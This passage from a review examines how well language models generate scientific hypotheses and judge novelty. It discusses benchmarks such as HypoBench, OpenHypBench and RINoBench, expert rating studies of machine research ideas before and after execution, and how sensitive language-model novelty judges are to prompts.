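A model cannot have memorised an invented dataset, but it may still guess the rule behind it. Liu, Huang and colleagues also asked the models for hypotheses without showing them any examples. In the easiest versions of the college admissions and shoe sales worlds, every model scored above 50%. A model can guess without data that good grades help an applicant. In the election and personality worlds, where the rules were less obvious, the scores were below 20%.

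To make guessing useless, the researchers inverted the admissions rules, so that an F in maths got a student in. Three of the four models could still find simple inverted rules, but in more complex inverted worlds the average score dropped below 15%. The inverted worlds test hypothesis generation better because the model had reason to think the right hypothesis was false.

### What newer models do

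*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than HypoBench did, using a benchmark called MechHypoBench in October 2026. The benchmark takes mechanisms from 244 published papers and uses them to generate outcomes for the conditions recorded in 150 unrelated real datasets. It replaces the papers' terms so that an agent will not recognise the source. The agent analyses the data and explains in its own words how the outcome arises.

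Xie and colleagues test what this hypothesis predicts instead of comparing it with the right one. They give a second language model only the hypothesis and a description of two conditions that the agent never saw, and the model predicts whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same between them. This method gives credit to a correct hypothesis even when its wording is unfamiliar, and gives little to a vague one.

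| Hypothesis given to the second model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with its equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Taken from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with HypoBench's because the tasks and scoring differ, but newer models still do worse on harder problems and fall well short of the truth. Even on the easy tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6%, less than a simple statistical fit that considers one factor at a time. Xie and colleagues classed a task as easy if this fit got seven to nine of ten comparisons right, so it averaged at least 70% on these tasks. Unlike the fit, however, the agent had to put its findings into words for another model to interpret.

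On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower than a hypothesis about an unrelated subject would. This may be partly because some tasks went unfinished. Agents had 30 minutes per task and, depending on the set-up, gave no valid answer on between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks. These were scored as if the agent had offered no hypothesis, so the scores reflect missing hypotheses as well as poor ones.

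### Finding the variable but not the hypothesis

A model can fail by looking in the wrong place or by misdescribing what it finds in the right one. *Searching for What Matters* (October 2026) separates these failures with a benchmark, OpenHypBench. An agent receives a table of one to ten million rows and 53 to 65 columns, along with an outcome such as whether a customer leaves. The agent has no research question and doesn't know how many effects there are to find. One hypothesis might be that customers who last bought something more than 47 days ago are six percentage points more likely to leave.

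The column names and value ranges come from public datasets, but the researchers planted 351 effects in the 15 tables. To check a hypothesis, they change the relevant variable in the hidden model that generated the table and see whether the outcome changes as predicted. An agent can therefore earn credit for a true hypothesis about an effect nobody planted, which a fixed answer key would mark wrong.

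The best system, HypAgent, recovered 51% of the planted hypotheses, and 47% of the distinct hypotheses it proposed were correct. Claude Code, a general programming agent running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered 39%, and 31% of its hypotheses were correct. HypAgent partly remedies the repetition seen in HypoSpace by subtracting the variation that each accepted hypothesis explains, then searching what is left. Without this step, duplicates rose by 69%.

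HypAgent missed 172 of the 351 planted hypotheses. In 53 of these cases it never found the relevant variable, in 87 it found the variable but described the wrong kind of relationship, and in 32 it got the size of the effect wrong. It therefore found the right variable for 298 hypotheses, or 85%, which would have been its score if naming the variable had earned full credit. It turned 60% of those 298 into a correct hypothesis, so its overall score was 51%.

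The main weakness was therefore in working out above what threshold, for which people and in which direction a variable acts. Every method struggled with thresholds, effects confined to a subgroup, and trends in the whole table that reverse within each group. The 32 errors of size are less serious because the benchmark allows a margin of only 10%, so an estimate of seven percentage points fails if the true effect is six. Counting these errors as successes would raise recovery to 60%, but failures to describe how a variable acts would still outnumber failures to find the variable.

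Results from MechHypoBench are similar. When Xie and colleagues gave agents summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions, scores rose by ten points, so the agents had been overlooking useful evidence. Even with the summaries, they scored well below a written statement of the true mechanism. Giving an agent the right variables or patterns therefore removes only part of the difficulty.

Guessing may have inflated OpenHypBench's scores too. Claude Opus 4.8 was told to suggest plausible effects to plant, based on the column names, and it also makes the final decision on whether an agent's hypothesis matches. A method that saw only summaries and 1,000 rows, and could not run code, recovered 33% of the planted effects, not far behind Claude Code. No method was given only the column names, so it is unclear how much of that 33% came from the data.

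### Incomplete evidence from real cases

HypoArena, the benchmark from *Before the Action*, does without a known answer so that it can use realistic evidence. Its 988 cases come from biomedical science, machine learning, social science, financial analysis, computer failures and accident investigations. A typical accident case includes the timeline, instrument readings and maintenance history, but omits the official cause. The model has to suggest explanations worth investigating and support each one. It gives one hypothesis in the three scientific domains and can give several in the others.

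Since several explanations may be reasonable at that stage, there is no answer key. Instead, a language model, Seed-2.0-pro, compares two sets of hypotheses at a time, and the researchers convert the results into ratings. Of the 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated highest, with almost equal scores, followed by GPT-5.4. The hypotheses from the original papers and reports, which were included anonymously, ranked fourth.

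The rank of the original hypotheses depended on the scoring method, so the results do not establish that three models now outdo professional investigators. When the researchers entered each model twice, once with a set of analytical techniques to apply, the original hypotheses ranked eighth of 31 in pairwise comparisons. The original hypotheses ranked first when the same judge scored each entry separately. A second judge agreed with the first on only 66% of individual comparisons, although it produced a similar overall ranking and the same top three. In finance, human experts also ranked the models much as Seed-2.0-pro did. The agreement was far weaker in biomedicine, with a rank correlation of 0.53 (1 means an identical order).

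GPT-5.4 also built the cases by removing the conclusions from the source documents and writing up the "original" hypotheses, so the models' hypotheses were compared with GPT-5.4's version of what the experts thought. GPT-5.4 was itself one of the models tested. It placed third, which doesn't suggest an obvious advantage, but the design doesn't rule one out.

More seriously, the judge does not check whether a hypothesis is true. Its criteria include grounding in the evidence, insight and usefulness for further investigation. A well-argued but wrong account of an accident could therefore beat a clumsy but correct one, even though investigators have since established the cause. This is defensible as a test of what is worth investigating, but it no longer compares hypotheses with a known answer.

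The evidence also partly reflects hindsight, because the conclusion was already available to GPT-5.4 when it selected which facts to include. An audit step checked that there was enough evidence to support the hidden hypothesis, whereas an investigator at the scene can't assume that the evidence is sufficient.

In the logs, some systems, especially those using the analytical techniques, worked out several plausible explanations in their notes but then submitted only a narrow selection. These systems had generated the hypotheses but failed at selecting them, which could not be seen from the final answers alone.

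### Searching a space that somebody else laid out

In HypoSpace, the researchers' program finds every valid hypothesis by checking the permitted combinations. A critic could say that the models are only searching a space that the designer supplied, and doing it worse than an ordinary program. The amount the designer supplies varies.

| Benchmark | What the designer provides | What the model has to work out |
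|---|---|---|
| HypoSpace | The parts, the permitted ways to combine them and a size limit | Every combination that fits |
| HypoBench | Texts or descriptions that express the relevant features | Which features matter, and the rule |
| MechHypoBench | Variables with labelled roles, such as prior exposure or stage of the process | How they interact |
| OpenHypBench | Named columns and an outcome | Which columns matter, how, for whom and by how much |
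| HypoArena | Facts that a model chose with the conclusion in view | Explanations that the facts could support |

All five tests still require generation, because the supplied material does not contain the hypotheses. A model given parts and rules for combining them has to construct each wiring and keep track of those it has already suggested, whereas a model shown 160 wirings only has to recognise the good ones. Real discovery is also possible within a fixed space of hypotheses. The robot Adam could form only hypotheses that its logical language could express, but it still added to what biologists knew about yeast.

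These worlds leave out the step that Adams and Leverrier took when they proposed a planet that was not in the catalogue. In OpenHypBench, the instructions for writing the planted effects allow only variables that are already columns in the data, so an agent never has to suppose that something unrecorded exists. HypoBench comes a little closer, since the model must find its own name for a feature that the texts only imply, but the feature is still in the texts.

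A high score on such a test therefore leaves open whether a model can propose a part that it wasn't given. A low score is more informative, because a model that misses explanations when it has all the parts is unlikely to do better when some are missing. But this inference is uncertain too, because artificial worlds remove much of the background knowledge that guides a search in real science, and Song and colleagues' models found excellent metal complexes despite answering detailed questions about them badly. Chen and colleagues do not claim to measure real discovery. If a model did propose something outside the designer's list, the marking program would have no entry for it, and someone who knows the field would have to judge whether the idea was good.

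## Scientists rating machine ideas, before and after the ideas are tried

There is no list of right answers outside artificial worlds, so researchers have asked experts to rate the ideas that models write. Experts can give credit to an unexpected idea and spot one that makes no sense. But they usually rate ideas before anyone has tried them, and it was unclear how far to trust such ratings until one group paid other researchers to carry out the ideas.

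### A blind comparison with 49 researchers

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and paid each $300 to write up one idea. Each idea had to be a new prompting method (a way of instructing a language model) for one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or writing better code. For each person's idea, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced another on the same topic.

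The people and the agent received the same topic descriptions, template and worked example. The agent also had further examples, the titles of its own earlier ideas and, in half of its attempts, summaries of ten related papers. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded near-duplicates, expanded the rest into research proposals and ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. So the agent both generated ideas and selected among them. The study's first author selected the proposals for a third set of 49, and only 17 of these matched the agent's choices.

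A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide who had written it, and the first author checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small trial, experts could then identify the source half of the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

The machine ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference that held whether the researchers treated reviews, ideas or reviewers as the unit of analysis. Feasibility and overall scores did not differ reliably (the overall scores were 4.85 for machine ideas and 4.68 for human ideas). When a person selected the machine ideas, their overall score rose to 5.34. On the review form, a 5 for novelty meant that an idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. The average machine idea was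 just short of a 6, and the average human idea was further below it.

The comparison favoured the agent in that its entries were the best it could find in a large pool. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers ranked their submission in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The study is good evidence about what people and an agent produce on request, but it did not compare the agent's ideas with researchers' best ones.

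### How many ideas are there in 4,000 attempts?

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas that the agent wrote on each topic were distinct, and new ones became rarer as it continued. If one distinct idea in a hundred is good, 4,000 attempts yield about two good ideas instead of forty. The agent repeated itself even though its instructions included the titles of its earlier ideas. The models in HypoSpace apparently did the same with block arrangements and wirings.

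The figure of 200 depends on what counts as a duplicate. Si and colleagues converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated two ideas as duplicates if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" had a similarity of 0.77, so they counted as two ideas, although both tell a model to consider several possible answers at once and attach a probability to each. Someone who judged duplicates more strictly might well have found fewer than 200 distinct ideas.

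### Forty-three researchers carry the ideas out

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to turn ideas from the first study into finished projects. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. After an average of 103 hours' work, each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know who or what had written the ideas, assessed the papers and code.

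| Average score (1–10) | 24 machine ideas, before | After | 19 human ideas, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

After the ideas were tried, the machine ideas scored lower than the human ones on every measure, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that the machine ideas' scores fell further from their earlier ratings. Their overall score dropped by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.004). Neither group did well on the overall scale, where 3 meant a clear rejection from a major AI conference and 4 was still a rejection.

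Luck may explain a little of the fall, at most about half a point. The 24 machine ideas had scored higher in the first study than machine ideas in general, which averaged 4.83 when the agent selected them and 5.32 when a person did, so some decline was likely anyway. The quality of the work does not seem to explain the fall. People spent less time on the machine ideas than on the human ones (94 hours against 113), but reviewers found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, and the code equally good.

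Six of the machine ideas called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. One reviewer had found the plan to use native speakers exciting, and another later criticised the finished project for lacking human evaluation. When Si and colleagues excluded these six ideas, the ratings of the remaining machine ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

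A better explanation is that the first reviewers had to imagine the results. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The second group could see whether the experiments had succeeded. The machine idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for instance, worked little better than a basic prompt for empathy. Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed weak comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the written ideas had almost entirely overlooked.

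The fall in the machine ideas' novelty scores is harder to explain, because whether a method is new doesn't depend on whether it works. The second review form counted papers up to December 2024 as existing work, while the first had stopped at July, so somebody might have published similar methods in between. But that should have lowered the human ideas' novelty score too, and it barely moved. The machine ideas may have looked less original once every step was spelled out, or disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinion of everything else, but the scores can't separate these explanations.

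### Can an expert tell which idea will work?

The ratings of the written ideas were poor predictors of how individual projects turned out. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for machine ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. A laboratory might have done about as well funding projects at random as using the first ratings to choose them. With so few projects, however, a moderate positive correlation is still possible.

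Other evidence suggests that experts are poor at this. The panels of five in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than guessing. Panel members voted with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time, so the agreement is weak evidence of a shared understanding of the field. Experts often wrongly preferred a method with more complex mathematics. If impressive descriptions mislead reviewers in the same way, reviewers would overrate ideas from language models, which can easily produce such descriptions.

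The descriptions may still contain useful clues. Wen and colleagues' trained system had some success comparing unpublished methods from the execution study. But there were so few comparisons that this is weak evidence that a program can detect what reviewers missed.

In *SciPredict*, specialists were about as inaccurate as the models, but they were much better at judging which of their predictions to trust. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and on 5% of those they considered least predictable. An expert's rating of an untried idea is probably more reliable if the expert also thinks the outcome is foreseeable.

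Trying every idea would avoid the problem, but each takes people about 100 hours, so they can't do this for thousands of ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a program that implements a model's ideas for training language models and runs the experiments in parallel. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that this program could run more than 90% of the ideas that two Claude 4.5 models produced for pre-training, the first stage of training. Progress often levelled off early when the researchers used the results to guide a search for better ideas. When they used the results to train the model that wrote the ideas, its average idea improved but its best ones did not, because it converged on simple ideas. Automatic testing reduces the need for people to rate ideas, but it still depends on the model to generate good ones.

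### Authors rate rivals to their own hypotheses

Both rating studies covered only prompting methods. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, looked at a much wider range of science. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and used a language model to extract each paper's background, the puzzle it addressed and its authors' hypotheses. They then gave 26 models only the background and the puzzle, and asked for new hypotheses.

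In one example, the background explains that some lenders make loans to groups, that every member is liable if one defaults, and that borrowers often repay these loans more reliably than individual ones. The human hypothesis for why this happens was that members monitor one another and put social pressure on anyone who might not pay. A model has to generate this hypothesis, but somebody has already found the question and mentioned the shared liability that the answer depends on.

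Sometimes a paper's puzzle is its hypothesis phrased as a question, as in "does A increase B?". To catch such leaks, Bao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase 1,000 human hypotheses 20 times each, and found that an embedding similarity threshold of 0.82 identified 95% of the rephrasings. They discarded any background or puzzle with a sentence above that threshold. The filter removes most paraphrases of the answer, but not facts that point towards it. Two of the 26 systems could also search the web, where the authors' preprints were already available.

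The researchers invited 112,101 authors to rate hypotheses based on their own papers. About 6% (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each author received five machine hypotheses, rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how likely they would be to study each one. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and past use of AI. The researchers had no comparison of the two groups' attitudes to AI, which might well influence who answers a survey about it.

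The researchers did not rate any human hypotheses alongside the models', so the ratings can't show whether the models' ideas were better or worse than people's. The researchers also chose the five hypotheses to be as different from one another as possible, so they were not a typical sample.

### A narrow spread and few null hypotheses

Before that choice, the models' hypotheses were often very similar. Bao and colleagues compared embeddings of the hypotheses that different models wrote for the same paper. The hypotheses from the 19 non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem at length, were closer to one another than those from any other group. Using many such models therefore adds less variety than one might expect, even when they come from different companies.

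The reasoning models covered a wider range and differed more from the non-reasoning models, from people and from one another. Model size alone did not explain this. But the researchers could not firmly conclude whether reasoning models covered a wider range than people. A wider range also does not mean better ideas, since an absurd hypothesis can be far from all the others. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and o3, are no longer current.

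All 26 models, including the reasoning models and the two that could search the web, wrote fewer null hypotheses than people did, and people did not write many. A null hypothesis claims that there is no effect, difference or relationship, for example that group liability makes no difference to repayment. Bao and colleagues suggest that models were trained on too few of them because scientists seldom publish null results. They also argue that writing a good null hypothesis requires knowing what a field expects, since the absence of an effect is interesting only if people thought there would be one.

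The wording of the request may partly explain why the models wrote fewer null hypotheses than human authors did. The models had to write hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible", and null results are hard to publish. But human authors have the same incentive to avoid them. It would be easy to repeat the experiment without the word "publishable", or to ask for null hypotheses directly and assess their quality.

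Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of this gap in 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences, published from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts without any null claim had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rise was greater in medicine, where researchers use AI more. The timing fits the idea that AI discourages null claims, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change, because researchers rarely report whether they used a model to help choose the hypothesis.

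### What "novel" means to a rater

Raters in the two projects answered different questions about novelty. In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues told reviewers to count everything online before July 2024 as existing work, so the score was meant to reflect whether an idea had already appeared online. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to earlier papers to justify the score. But reviewers spent only about half an hour on each idea, and one who neither knew of an earlier version nor found it would rate the idea as new, so the score partly measures whether an idea is new to the reviewer.

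Bao and colleagues asked authors to judge novelty against the supplied background. A hypothesis that only rephrased the background scored 1, one with new but expected elements scored 5, and one that stood out and followed an unconventional line of reasoning scored 9. An old idea could therefore score high if the background did not mention it.

A practice question made this explicit. Participants could not continue until they correctly picked the more novel of two explanations for urban pupils' poor science results. The right answer was that dense urban environments train the brain to respond quickly and weaken the slow reasoning that science needs. The other explanation, larger classes, counted as less novel because the background had already mentioned class size. Raters therefore learn that a far-fetched hypothesis can score well for novelty as long as it is unlike the background. This definition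 is defensible because probability is scored separately, but the novelty score should not be read alone. Neither form includes a question about whether an idea was new to the model, which no reader could judge from the text.

Raters also disagree about which ideas are best. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves' scores put the same ideas at the top and bottom. They agreed 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. By the same measure, agreement was 66% at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024, two major AI conferences where reviewers read finished papers. Averages over a hundred reviews can still reveal a difference between two groups of ideas, which is how the study found that reviewers rated the machine ideas as more novel. But a single idea's novelty score is unreliable because it comes from only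 two to four reviewers who may disagree.

### Why authors may be biased either way

Bao and colleagues surveyed authors who knew their puzzles better than almost anyone but had already committed to an answer. These authors tended to prefer hypotheses that resembled their own. For each 0.1 increase in embedding similarity to the author's hypothesis, the probability rating rose by about 0.34 points and the novelty rating fell by about 0.32. Willingness to study the idea rose by about 0.13 points, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for the idea's other ratings.

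The paper calls this similarity the strongest single driver of adoption, which is misleading because the variables have different scales. One extra point for probability raised willingness to study an idea by 0.31, about as much as a 0.25 increase in similarity would. One extra point for novelty added only 0.12, so authors evidently cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was new.

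The authors may have preferred familiar ideas out of vanity, or because of what they knew. They had usually tested their own hypothesis, so if the evidence supported it, they had good reason to think that a similar one was true. They may have rated familiar ideas as less novel simply because people are rarely surprised by what they already believe. Whatever the reasons, a model that rediscovers the authors' answer scores lower on novelty and higher on the other scale.

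Bias against the machine ideas is just as plausible. A rival hypothesis implies that the authors may have missed something, and they know the objections to it better than an outsider would. They also read in the survey that the hypotheses came from AI and that some might be intentionally weak, whereas the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study did not know which ideas came from a machine. Some scientists replied to the invitation with hostile messages, and others with praise.

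The results for senior scientists suggest that attitudes mattered. Frequently cited scientists were less willing to study the machine hypotheses than their colleagues were, especially in the social sciences, but they did not rate them as significantly less novel, feasible or probable. Their reluctance must come from something else, such as distrust of AI or already having plenty of ideas. A fairer test would mix machine hypotheses with unpublished human ones and hide the source from both the authors and independent experts.

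### Programs in place of raters

Bao and colleagues used 25,139 sets of ratings to check whether language models reproduce scientists' judgements. They gave three models the same definitions and scales as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or probability. The models scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the scale, and explicitly encouraging them to use the extremes did little to change this. Letting a model search the literature helped somewhat, and in most cases so did showing it the scientist's own hypotheses.

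A correlation of 0.35 is weak, but a perfect score was never possible because most hypotheses have a rating from only one author, which partly reflects that person's tastes and mood. Suppose that two scientists' ratings of the same hypothesis had a correlation of 0.3. A program that perfectly captured what scientists have in common would then have a correlation of only √0.3, or about 0.55, with a single scientist's ratings. The actual highest possible correlation is unknown because the survey has no second rating for most hypotheses.

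The researchers also tested programs on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had scored differently. Simple measures of novelty, such as the share of unfamiliar phrases or how low a probability a language model assigned to the text, did little better than chance. The results for language models depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

| Pairwise accuracy on novelty | Scoring each hypothesis separately | Choosing between the two |
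|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 61% |

The results in the first column look worse than guessing because a model gets no credit when it gives both hypotheses the same score. A model that ties on 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest would score 30%. The second column has no ties, but the answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

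For comparison, Bao and colleagues calculated that two reviewers at the same conference prefer the same paper in a pair 61% of the time. The best language model matches this figure when it chooses directly, but the tasks are too different to conclude much from that. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings and gave it the author's own hypotheses as a guide to taste. On novelty, it agreed with the scientists on 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in the social sciences.

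A program can learn to predict which hypothesis a scientist will call more novel. This could help sort a long list for a particular reader, but the program also learns that reader's biases, including any preference for familiar ideas. Nobody tested the hypotheses in the survey, so we can't tell from its ratings whether the ones that scientists or programs ranked higher were true.

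## Language models as judges of novelty

Bao and colleagues trained a program on scientists' ratings, but most people who build idea-generating systems have no such ratings, so they use an ordinary language model as a novelty judge. The model either classifies an idea as new or not new, or picks the more novel of two ideas. Tournaments and majority votes combine these judgments.

Language models are useful as judges mainly because they can sort more ideas than anyone will read, such as the 4,000 an agent might write on one topic, at little expense. Researchers also use them afterward to measure how novel a system's output is. According to *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), the first version of the AI Scientist, an agent that goes from an idea to a finished paper, filters its ideas for novelty. AI-Researcher and Robin, by contrast, only choose among their own candidates, which doesn't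 establish that the winner is new.

### Labels from conference reviews

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on its setup. The study started with submissions to the ICLR 2026 conference, which publishes its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality, and an annotator agreed with its reading of 47 out of 50 passages.

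A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with ratings in the top tenth of its area. It counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected the paper with ratings in the bottom tenth. The judges saw only abstracts, without the experimental results.

The researchers made two sets of 154 pairs. In the human-only set, each novel paper is paired with a less novel one from the same area. In the other set, it is paired with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote when given only the name of the area and an instruction to generate a novel idea. Nobody had reviewed these ideas, so the researchers assumed that each was less novel than the paper it was paired with.

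To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing whether a human or a machine had written each idea. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed to pick the human idea in 25 of them. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the machine ideas novel. One person's opinion of 30 pairs can't confirm every label, but most of these pairs were the ones most likely to be mislabeled.

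The six judges were three versions of GPT-5 and three Claude models, all trained before the submission deadline. Each judge compared each pair six times, three times in each order, and its answer was the idea it picked more often. A tie counted as a wrong answer. With the standard prompt, pairwise accuracy was 74% to 84% on the human-only set and 40% to 86% on the set with machine ideas. The human-only figures probably overstate how well the judges detect novelty, because the novel papers also had the best ratings overall, so a judge could score well by recognising good work.

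### One sentence about reviewers

Sternlicht and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. The wording of the question had the largest effect.

| What the prompt asks | Opus 4.6, human-only | GPT-5.4, human-only | Opus 4.6, human against machine | GPT-5.4, human against machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more novel, by these criteria? (standard) | 82.5% | 83.1% | 86.4% | 77.9% |
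| Reviewers judged one novel and the other not. Which one? | 78.6% | 83.1% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Which one is novel? | 57.8% | 76.0% | 72.7% | 40.9% |
| Reviewers judged one more novel. Which one? | 77.3% | 80.5% | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The third prompt is nearly identical to the second but leaves out the reviewers. On the pairs with machine ideas, this omission changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Ties account for little of the difference. Without the reviewers, GPT-5.4 chose the machine idea in 49% of pairs, more often than it chose the human one.

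The sentence that helped so much was false, since no reviewer had seen the machine ideas. On the human-only pairs, where it was true, neither judge in the table did better than with the standard prompt. The mention of a top conference may have led the models to judge ideas by their resemblance to published papers rather than by their novelty.

Sternlicht and colleagues tried to rule out the effect of writing style by converting every idea into a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism. The gap grew, with GPT-5.4 scoring 90.3% with the reviewers in the prompt and 22.1% without them. The style of the abstracts therefore can't fully explain the gap, though a plan may still reveal its origin, for instance through how specific its method is.

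Other changes helped one judge and hurt another. The standard prompt warns against giving credit for stringing common methods together. When judges assessed human papers one at a time, deleting this and two other warnings raised GPT-5.4's score by ten points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost seven. On pairs that included machine ideas, the deletion lowered all six judges' scores, perhaps because machine ideas are often strings of common methods. A prompt that works with one judge on human papers may therefore fail with another judge or on the machine ideas it is meant to assess.

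### More reading and more thinking

One remedy is to let the judge read earlier papers. Sternlicht and colleagues supplied five related abstracts per idea, which improved pairwise accuracy for only some judges, and by at most 16 points. They also gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, unlimited web searches and had it assess ideas one at a time. It scored 78 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels. Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost.

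The researchers read ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, GPT-5.4 had judged a machine-generated idea for modelling taste and smell to be a broad composition of known parts. After it was given five papers, none of which contained the whole combination, it called the idea novel. The opposite happened when it was given separate papers on the two halves of an idea that reviewers had praised, which it then called "a direct combination of existing ingredients". The prompt told the judge to assess novelty in relation to the supplied papers, and it apparently followed this instruction too literally, without considering whether an idea missing from those papers had appeared in other earlier research.

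*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) also found that a literature search can change the result. Its judge preferred the authors' version of an idea on novelty in 19 pairs and the rival version in 3. When the judge had to check each claim against earlier literature, it preferred the authors' version in 13 pairs and the rival version in 9.

Reducing the judges' reasoning effort usually made no difference, and GPT-5.4 improved by about six points when it assessed ideas one at a time.

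Specialised judges did worse than plain prompts. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Idea Novelty Checker, which retrieves papers, filters and ranks them, and compares the idea with the closest ones. Several of its creators also worked on the new study, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. Running on Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 64 on the set with machine-generated ideas and cost $31. The AI Scientist's judge scored 77 and cost $82. Opus 4.6 with an ordinary prompt and low reasoning effort scored 85 for less than $3.

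### Two different verdicts can't both be right

Changes in a judge's verdict between prompts reveal errors even if the machine ideas' labels are guesses and the accuracy figures therefore mean little. If a judge rates idea A as more novel under one prompt and idea B as more novel under another, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, whichever idea is newer.

GPT-5.4's two prompts disagreed on 86 of the 154 pairs, so between them they made at least 86 mistakes. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed 72%, whatever the correct labels are, and the two prompts can't both be reliable. Wrong labels could only change which prompt looks better.

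The second and fourth prompts in the table both ask what reviewers thought, yet GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 59.7% when "novel" became "more novel". This counts against a better objection, which is that the prompts ask different questions. Reviewers can be mistaken, so a judge might consistently believe that A is novel and that reviewers chose B. But researchers who use these prompts report the answers to all of them as novelty.

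*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) had already found language-model judges unstable and biased across creative writing, problem-solving and research ideas.

### The verdict that models avoid

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) uses a harder test than comparing ideas from opposite ends of a conference's ratings. Its benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers gave numerical novelty scores. Schopf and Färber kept only papers whose reviewers differed by no more than one point, and converted the average scores to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A judge receives the idea and, on average, 25 related papers, then gives a score and a reason.

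None of the seven models tested correctly identified any idea as not novel. The models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4. The best model, GPT-5, had an F1 of 17.2, averaged over the five possible scores. A program that guessed at random, giving each score as often as the reviewers did, would get about 20.

Schopf and Färber note in the models' favour that their scores were typically only about one point off. But that is easy to achieve on a five-point scale, since a program that answered 3 every time would be off by 0.86 points on average, slightly less than GPT-5's 0.93. Contamination doesn't explain the models' errors, because having seen these papers and their public reviews in training should have made the scores more accurate.

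The models' reasons were much better than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known. Reviewers judged one idea, about training neural networks to learn Green's functions (which are used to solve differential equations), to be a known approach and scored it 1. Claude Opus 4.5 also wrote that the core components were well established, but it called the combination "somewhat novel" and gave it a 3. A researcher who reads only the explanation could easily trust the score too much.

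### Experts prefer the authors' questions

The two benchmarks discussed so far take their labels from reviews of human papers. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) asked experts and language model judges to compare the same human and machine work. Their benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions from 746 recent computer science papers. A question is easier to assess than a full idea because nobody has to work out whether a method would succeed.

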